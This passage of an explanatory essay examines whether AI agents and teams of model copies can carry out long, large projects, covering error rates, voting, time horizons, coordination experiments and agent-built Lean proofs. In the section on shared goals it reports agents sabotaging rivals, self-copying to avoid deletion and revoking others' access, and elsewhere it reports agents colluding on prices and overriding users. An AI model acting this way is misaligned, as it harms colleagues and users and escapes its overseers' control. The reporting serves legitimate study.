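Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these contained, the more likely a model was to make another at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models still had this problem, but reasoning before answering prevented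 it. The accuracy of Qwen3's "thinking" models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, these results imply a success rate per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long.

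These were 2025 models, and current ones are much stronger. But the test is easier than real work, because each step has one correct answer and the model never has to decide what to do next. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### Repairing errors and outvoting them

The compounding formula treats every error as fatal, but many are not. If a check catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, a 1% error rate becomes 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and a later one, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

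Repair depends on somebody noticing the error while it is still easy to fix. A programming agent often finds out within seconds, when a test fails, but a builder who has put the foundations in the wrong place may not find out for months. Even a large error need not end a project, though. The Manhattan Project recovered after its plutonium gun design failed.

Another way to reduce errors is to run several copies on the same step and take the majority answer. Suppose each of three copies is wrong with probability *e*. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or all three are, so its error rate is at most

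3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³.

When *e* is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 97%.

The calculation works only if the copies' errors are independent. If all three copies always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 1%. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all the copies make the same mistake on one step in a thousand, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as the simple calculation suggests, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.1%.

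Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

Their system, MAKER, used a fresh run of the model for every move. Each run received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. MAKER sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

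If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against a single wrong one, the chance that the correct answer is first to lead by *k* votes is

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>].

With a 0.1% error rate and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the million moves is about one in a thousand. Without voting, an error would be virtually certain. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting per step.

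But its errors were not fully independent. Before the filter removed suspicious answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than chance would predict, and one step needed 18 rounds to settle. Sinha and colleagues also found that majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps a model could execute. The two results are compatible if voting works much better on single steps than on long answers. When each vote covers many steps, two copies rarely produce the same sequence, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

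The puzzle is also unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, every step had one right answer, and the position of the disks contained all the information the next run needed. An ordinary computer program could solve it in a moment. MAKER shows that a million-step task can succeed despite a high error rate per step, but somebody first has to divide the task into equally small steps. It is hard to see how anyone would do that for choosing a hospital site or persuading a supplier to wait for payment.

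### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how often current models repeat the same mistake. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A model passed a group only if it answered all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total. The same five models passed 86% of groups on average.

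If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. Clustering also makes the errors harder to fix by trying again. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and its chance of being right at least once in four tries was only 97.9%.

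Using different models may not solve this either, since they often fail on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and in one group of four variants, 15 of them failed on the same variant, while the other three caused few problems. Rewording the question looks more promising. A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in most groups where the stronger models made any mistake, only one variant caused trouble. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a step before each vote for much the same reason.

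The 86% figure is not a general measure of reliability, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed and did not let the models use tools. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. Still, the results suggest that an operation staffed by copies of one model would have blind spots that nobody on the staff could see. Human colleagues also share some blind spots, but they differ more from one another than copies do.

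### How long a task current models can complete

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Progress then accelerated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026 she had predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

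By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

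*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An estimated horizon of one working week could then be anything from about two days to more than two weeks.

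The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI increases with the time a task takes humans. They estimated that difficulty barely increases between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

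### What time horizons leave out

METR designed most of its original tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. A hospital director, by contrast, has a partly unclear goal, must deal with people who have their own plans, and can't use a program to check whether the chosen site was a good one. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled more in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

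The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same generation of models can complete a week of well-specified programming. Training is one likely reason for the difference. AI companies can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they have no comparably quick and reliable way to reward a good choice of research direction.

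*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates how much this matters in practice by comparing extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons were projected, not measured directly, so errors in the projection could explain part of the gap. But a factor of 33 would reduce a horizon of one working week to a little over an hour.

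A large operation is also many tasks rather than one very long task in METR's sense. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different workers could do them at once. A long task, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem, is hard to split. Most of the work on a hospital consists of fairly short tasks, and an AI with a one-week horizon might be able to do many of them. However, keeping the whole plan coherent takes as long as the project does.

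So it is difficult to say what horizon an AI would need to run a large operation. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a sceptical essay about the measure, reports METR's suggestions that an AI might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate a substantial part of AI research, and a horizon of one month to cause catastrophic harm to society. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week already meets the first threshold. But other models from the same period failed to design a useful evaluation, which suggests either that the threshold was too low or that no threshold on well-specified tasks would be enough.

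The AI Futures Project has similar doubts. It called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but it cannot say which horizon, if any, would match its Automated Coder. One reason is that if an AI were as good as human experts at tasks of every length, there would be no length at which it fell behind them. Another is that an AI might complete month-long tasks of the kind METR can check and still lack something that a real coding team needs.

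### Memory and learning during a long task

Someone who spends three years on a hospital project learns many things that aren't in any manual, such as which contractor's estimates to distrust and why the planners rejected the cheaper site. A language model keeps information mainly in its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and in its context, which is the text it can consult while working. The context includes its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. A typical deployed model's parameters do not change as it works, so it has to keep whatever it learns in its context or in notes that it can reopen.

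A longer context can make a model less accurate. Even when Sinha and colleagues gave models an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. This problem almost disappeared in the largest models, but 100 rounds of addition is a very short history compared with a year of correspondence. Old mistakes in the record can also mislead a model, an effect called self-conditioning. Deleting earlier turns reduced this effect in models that did not reason before answering, which suggests that it sometimes helps to remove part of the record.

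By design, MAKER discarded almost all information after each move. This was safe because the next run needed only the position of the disks. No such complete summary exists for a hospital project. An agent writing notes for its successor has to guess which details will matter. For example, the reason for rejecting a site could seem trivial in the first year but become important in the third, when somebody proposes an extension.

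METR's tests reveal little about learning on the job, because the people and the AI agents both start with almost no background. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelance contractors, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's normal work. Experienced staff do the same task faster because they already know the project. To measure what an AI learns over a long operation, researchers would have to compare its second year of work with its first, and any improvement with that of a person in the same job.

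An operator could retrain a model on a project's records, or save a copy's complete memory state and resume from it. Saving the state prevents the loss of information but does not make the model better at using it. Retraining could, but the operator would need to know which of the project's decisions were good, and many can't be judged until years later.

Poor memory would matter less in some jobs than in others. An AI with good written instructions might do well in jobs like those of Hanford's construction workers, few of whom stayed long. But Groves and Oppenheimer had to know the project's history well enough to see which neglected idea was worth reviving.

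## Whether copies of an AI can work as an organisation

If an operator fills every role with a copy of an AI, the copies still have to pass on what they know, catch one another's mistakes and work towards the same result in order to function as an organisation. They have some advantages over people at this, and some weaknesses that people don't have.

### Why copies might coordinate better than people

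Much of the delay that Brooks's law describes comes from teaching newcomers, and a copy of an experienced AI worker that includes its memory needs no teaching. Genewein and colleagues add that an operator could train one copy as a specialist and then run many copies of it. For example, a company building forty hospitals could train a copy on fire regulations and have a duplicate working on every site the next morning.

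This advantage is greatest at the moment of copying. A month later, the copy handling the foundations knows things that the copy handling permits does not. The copies can share records or pool their training updates, but Genewein and colleagues warn that observing someone else's experience is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. Suppose a purchasing agent drops the cheapest supplier because of a phone call that was never recorded in the files. A copy that learns from the files may conclude that cheap suppliers are bad.

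The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built an argument on these advantages in a 2025 essay about companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel complains that people think too much about how clever each model will be and overlook collective advantages that "have nothing to do with raw IQ", because AIs can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved". (Distilling means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another.) An automated company with one excellent AI site manager could put a copy of it on every site, whereas a human manager can only be on one site at a time. The company could also copy a whole department that worked well, which human companies find difficult because so much of a department's knowledge is in people's heads.

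Patel's argument gives a good reason to expect an automated company to spread any ability it has quickly. But copying doesn't supply an ability that the original lacks, and it spreads the original's faults just as quickly.

Genewein and colleagues describe two broad ways to organise a collective of AGIs. In a decentralised collective, agents trade with each other and use auctions and prices to coordinate their work. If the agents on a building site had to bid for time on the crane, each could judge from the price how badly the others needed it, and nobody would have to collect all their reasons. In a centralised collective, a few agents gather information and plan for everyone else.

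An internal market works only if the agents compete. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran experiments on groups of agents in August 2026. According to a Chinese summary of the study, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), agents in a simulated market colluded on prices without communicating directly, by reading one another's public signals. Agents that think alike may find this easy, and the resulting prices would then be a poor guide to what is scarce.

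### A chief executive that can talk to every worker

Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive could, quite literally, talk to every employee, which would make deep hierarchies less necessary.

Suppose each layer of management passes on 95% of the details that matter. An instruction that goes through five layers arrives with 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, of them, compared with 95% if the chief executive gives it directly. Reports going up the hierarchy lose details in the same way.

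An AI chief executive could read a daily report from every worker in a large organisation. If 100,000 workers each sent 200 words a day, it would receive 20 million words, roughly 200 books. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds. At one book a second, the reading would take less than four minutes.

Understanding the reports is harder than reading them, because the chief executive has to notice when a remark from the electricians contradicts one from the architects, and models tend to become less accurate as they handle more material at once. The operator could divide the reports among 50 copies of the chief executive, but those copies would have to summarise their findings for one another, which would bring back a layer of management, although a faster one.

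Easy communication may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little. An AI that can send a company's board everything has less need to work out what matters than a manager with ten minutes to brief them. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions anyway, but they don't regard the question as settled.

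One of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents can combine what each knows. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Suppose a committee of four is choosing a hospital site. All four have read an attractive brochure for the riverside site, but only one has seen the flood report. The committee chooses well only if that member shares the report and the others give it more weight than the majority's opinion.

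Azhar and Warren (2026) found in *Why one AI is better than four* that, after discussion, groups of four agents from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

So most of these groups failed at a task well within each member's ability. This is a reason to centralise wherever one agent can hold all the relevant evidence. Where no single agent can, the members have to know whom to believe, and no simple instruction seems to achieve this. 冷眸 reports that telling the agents to be more sceptical made them dismiss correct dissenters, while telling them to stay open made them easier to manipulate. Human organisations handle the problem partly through reputation and job titles, which is why the board listens to the flood engineer about floods even when she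 is outnumbered.

### Shared blind spots and missing specialists

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens two of the usual reasons for having many workers: averaging their judgements and having them check each other.

Suppose *n* workers each estimate the cost of a hospital, their errors are equally large on average, and any two workers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

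*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

workers whose errors are independent. If *ρ* is 0.2, ten workers are worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and a million are worth 5. However many copies the operator adds, the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*. Human estimators' errors are correlated too, so what matters is how much higher *ρ* is among copies.

Checking suffers in a similar way. Suppose workers make an error on 2% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine errors out of ten, so that 0.2% of tasks end up wrong. Now suppose that 30% of the errors come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares and therefore never catches. The share of tasks that end up wrong rises to

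2% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.74%.

A second reviewer of the same kind reduces this only to 0.61%. A human reviewer, or one built on a different model, would probably help more if its blind spots were different.

Similar behaviour can also cause trouble when nobody has made a mistake. 冷眸 describes congestion in Anthropic's experiments, where each agent made a sensible choice but they all chose the same thing. If a thousand copies independently work out that Tuesday morning is the best time to book the crane, they will all try to book it then.

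Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. They think current AI collectives gain mostly from parallel work. Specialisation among agents is often superficial, since an operator may only tell one copy that it is the accountant and another that it is the engineer. They say it is an open question whether a group of identical models can achieve the same kind of synergy as a group of different people.

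A lack of specialists may matter less for copies of an AI than for people. People specialise partly because a trade takes years to learn, so one person can learn only a few. A model that already knows accounting and engineering has less to gain from dividing them between two copies, and a single copy that does both doesn't need to coordinate with another. The lack of specialists matters more when a problem needs different ways of thinking rather than different knowledge.

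An operator can get real diversity by training copies separately or by mixing models from different companies. But only copies that are still similar can pool their raw training updates, so more diversity makes it harder for them to share what they learn. Mixing models also doesn't automatically help. Azhar and Warren report that when they blended several models' answers in an earlier test, the blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

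### Whether copies share goals

Copies of one model have the same training and no wages to protect, so they might have the same goals. If they did, the principal-agent problem would largely disappear, and an automated organisation could save much of what human organisations spend on contracts, audits and bonuses.

Another Anthropic experiment shows why this may not happen. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the design. Three agents running on the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Only one version could run on the server at a time, and nobody told the agents about one another. When an agent found its work had disappeared, it assumed somebody was sabotaging it.

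The agents then wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Some of the scripts copied themselves and changed their names to avoid deletion. Some agents also removed their rivals' access to the machine. One of them, running on the model Claude Mythos Preview, reasoned that removing access could harm real colleagues, but that otherwise the three agents would keep overwriting each other forever.

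Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their hostile code, apologised in writing and asked a person to step in.

The experiment was harsh. A competent manager would not have given those incompatible orders, and three human contractors who received them without knowing about each other might also have suspected sabotage. But large organisations do give incompatible orders by accident, as when the finance department wants a cheaper roof and the clinical department wants a helicopter pad on it. Identical training did not stop the copies from treating their own assignment as the one that mattered, and even when they reached a truce, somebody with authority had to decide which version to keep.

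Agents that work for different people have similar difficulties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and the setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about other people.

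Ordinary management practices helped. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. In the food-ordering task, preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again, which suggests that many of the failures came from the procedure rather than from bad luck.

Shared goals would not be enough if the goals were bad. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026), Anthropic found that AI organisations improved their business scores across 12 simulated consulting and software tasks but fell behind on ethics. A group can divide a job so finely that no member sees the harm done by the whole, as has often happened in human organisations.

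### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every combination the same tools and the same limit on total computation, so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work.

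The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system combined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had a lead agent, but the other agents could also talk among themselves.

The table shows the change in average success rate, relative to a single agent, for the worst and best of the four kinds of team Kim and colleagues tested.

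| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information across websites | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| System administration and similar command-line work | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read regulatory filings while others looked into different parts of the question, whereas a single agent working through the same sources in order did not get far enough into any of them. In Minecraft, an independent team lowered the success rate from 57% to 17%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team used three agents for the same task, but only the one that made the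 wall did necessary work. The other two looked up the recipe and checked the stock of materials, which every agent could already see.

A team of agents helps when a job has parts that can be done separately, and hurts when each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues used measurable features of the tasks and teams to predict which form of organisation would do best, and were right for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing. Their statistical model was much worse at predicting scores, explaining only about 37% of the variation.

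They also report that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to do harm. This ceiling looks more like a tendency than a firm rule, because a single agent already managed 63% of the office tasks and a decentralised team still improved on that slightly. A firm rule would mean that teams became less useful as models improved. The ceiling is also partly arithmetic, since an 81% improvement on a 63% success rate would exceed 100%.

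Checking the work also mattered. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The equal limit on computation makes the comparison fair, but it also makes it unlike most organisations. A team of four had to share one agent's budget, so each member had less room to think. A company that takes on three more workers normally pays for three more workers. Kim and colleagues' results show whether dividing a fixed effort among several agents is worthwhile, not how much a company could achieve by adding more. Their models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones. (An earlier study that they cite, Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent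 LLM Systems Fail?* from 2025, had already identified 14 types of failure in still older systems.)

Anthropic tested stronger models on a job that divides easily, searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. It gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and used a separate agent to judge whether each reported flaw was new and real. As 冷眸 reports, the coordinated agents, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that searched without communicating found 21.

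This difference exaggerates the value of coordination. The coordinated group used about 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), while the separate agents used about 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the software that the separate agents were not told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods cost roughly the same per flaw.

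Besides searching faster, the group's members built tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw and decided for themselves where to look. But the group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would use both methods.

The results were worse when the tasks depended on one another. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026) reports that even an agent acting as chief executive could not keep order. 冷眸 adds that groups sometimes reduced conflict by dividing the work so completely that the agents hardly interacted. But somebody still has to make the pieces fit together at the end.

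Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the company's own account of the study, offers an explanation. Agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. If this is right, current agents should do better in an organisation made of short, well-specified assignments than in one that relies on informal cooperation. Much of a hospital project could be divided into such assignments, though the electricians and architects will still need to talk when an operating theatre moves.

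### What extra agents cost

Even when a team succeeds, it usually uses more computation than one agent would. In his September 2026 essay *Swarm scaling*, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Toby Ord estimated that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the members worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in about half the time.

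Economists describe this kind of loss with a "stepping on toes" parameter, *λ*. In Ord's version, *n* agents achieve as much as one agent with *n*<sup>*λ*</sup> times as many tokens as each of them uses. To match a given performance, the team therefore needs

time = 1/*n*<sup>*λ*</sup> and total tokens = *n*<sup>1−*λ*</sup>,

both relative to a single agent. The example of four agents corresponds to a *λ* of 0.5. Ord found that ten times as many agents were worth between three and five times as much work by one agent, so *λ* is between about 0.48 and 0.70. Clark notes that teams of people behave in much the same way.

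If this pattern continued, 1,000 agents would finish 27 to 125 times faster than one agent and use 8 to 37 times as many tokens. An operator with a deadline and plenty of computing power might accept the extra token use, but one with little computing power would do better to run a single agent and wait.

The pattern may not continue that far. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens each agent used when teams of different sizes built web applications. Under Ord's formula, this number should keep falling as the team grows. Instead, it fell up to about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that size total token use grew faster than the team did. Tokens per agent are a rough guide to how long the work takes, which suggests that adding more agents was no longer speeding up the work much, if at all.

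Anthropic's 45 agents worked productively on a job with more independent parts, so eight is not a natural limit on AI teams. But a hospital is more like a web application than a search for security flaws, because its parts have to work together. A large operation would probably need many small teams with clear boundaries between them, much as the Manhattan Project relied on contractors that rarely had to deal with each other. Somebody would have to draw those boundaries well, and none of these experiments tested that with thousands of agents.

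### Whether a collective could be superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues think that enough AGIs could amount to a superintelligence. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first ones, and find it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI. They think the important question is whether computing power can keep growing for long enough.

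They also draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can be an agent with beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to build a hospital only if the site is both safe and affordable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only safe, and the third thinks it is only affordable. Two directors think the site is safe and two think it is affordable, so a board that votes on each condition separately will decide to build, although two directors think it shouldn't. The board's decision depends on its voting rules as well as its members' opinions. This makes it reasonable to assess a group's intelligence separately from that of its members, but the group could turn out to be less intelligent than they are, as in the hidden-profile experiment.

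Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running more agents is enough to create superintelligence. He argues that more agents can mostly solve many problems sooner, but that the benefit of adding them to solve harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. He concedes that there is little experimental evidence so far and that the returns could improve.

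Two ways of scoring a team make the disagreement clearer. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams working through networks of steps, where each step becomes available only when the steps before it are finished. It scores each run by coverage, the share of steps finished, and by the highest value among the finished steps. Coverage matters most for building a hospital, where every ward needs wiring, while the highest value matters most in a search for a new drug, where one excellent candidate is worth more than many mediocre ones.

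Adding agents improves the best result more slowly than it increases the amount of work. Suppose the quality of one model's attempts at a problem follows a bell curve and the attempts are independent. The best of 1,000 attempts will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each thousandfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, and the gains are smaller still if the copies tend to have the same ideas. Somebody also has to recognise the best attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a hospital strategy.

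But members of a good organisation build on one another's results, so repeated attempts are a poor model of how it works. A company of fairly ordinary engineers can design and build a modern airliner, which no individual could do however many times they tried. Naam's argument is therefore stronger for problems that need one exceptional idea than for problems that many people can solve piece by piece. Large operations consist mostly of problems that can be solved piece by piece, with a few decisions at the top that need an exceptional idea. A collective could run such an operation without being superintelligent, as human organisations do.

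To show that a collective was superintelligent, researchers would first have to compare it with a single copy of the same model that had as many tokens and as much time as it could use. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents, doesn't by itself show how much the swarm added to the underlying model's ability. Researchers could then add agents and see whether the group began to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only solved the same problems sooner. Continued gains on harder problems would be strong evidence against Naam's view.

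The tests would also need a human comparison, which under Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI would be a large expert organisation rather than one person. They should include work whose parts depend on one another, evidence scattered among many members, and goals that conflict. Success at software and mathematics alone would not be enough, because a collective could outperform every software company and still be unable to get four members to agree on the right hospital site.

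## Large projects that AI agents have carried out

Most laboratory tests of agent teams use short tasks with known answers, but during 2026 several companies gave agents whole projects. The best documented of these were in mathematics and software. In other trials, agents have run shops, a simulated town and a colony in a video game. Attackers have also used agents to break into computer networks. The cases differ in size and in whether the agents had a way to check that each part of their work was right.

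### Two very long proofs

Two of the biggest projects formalised mathematical proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A formalised proof must include the obvious steps that a proof for human readers skips. Proofs also rely on centuries of earlier results, and mathematicians had formalised only a small part of these.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. People working on a formal version expected it to take years, but in August 2026 dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic finished a formal version in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library the proof builds on. According to the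 timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the finished proof contains 29,511 theorems.

The people involved wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they did not have to find a strategy.

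People also designed the system that kept the agents organised. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and any other agent could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it started, which caught several false statements early.

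The agents were much worse at predicting how long things would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, and they finished it that evening. The night before, one agent had estimated that a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) would take a few days. Another noticed that the lemma, as stated, depended on a result that the project had estimated would take months. Bad estimates do little harm when every worker is always available, but they would be expensive on a hospital project, where the nurses have to give notice at their old jobs.

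*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. One agent was the lead and was told to divide the problem among the other 999. They had general tools, including a shared database where they could claim tasks and leave notes. The team took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

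The second team had advantages besides its size. It ran on a newer model, and it started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The result is therefore good evidence that a thousand agents can divide up the work within a plan, but weaker evidence that they can make the plan.

The other formalisation was bigger and concerned the finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians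 directed dozens of agents for 24 days and ended up with about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

People did more on this project than on Fermat's theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. They also publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start, which breaks the proof into about a hundred milestones.

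The published proof needed repairs. Most of the errors were small, such as misprints, but the team had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The worst problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The team took a different route around it and produced a new theorem in the process. Los Alamos had a somewhat similar problem when a design that everybody relied on failed and somebody had to find another. Because mathematicians worked on the proof with the agents, it is hard to know whether the agents could have managed the repair alone.

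### Rewriting software that already works

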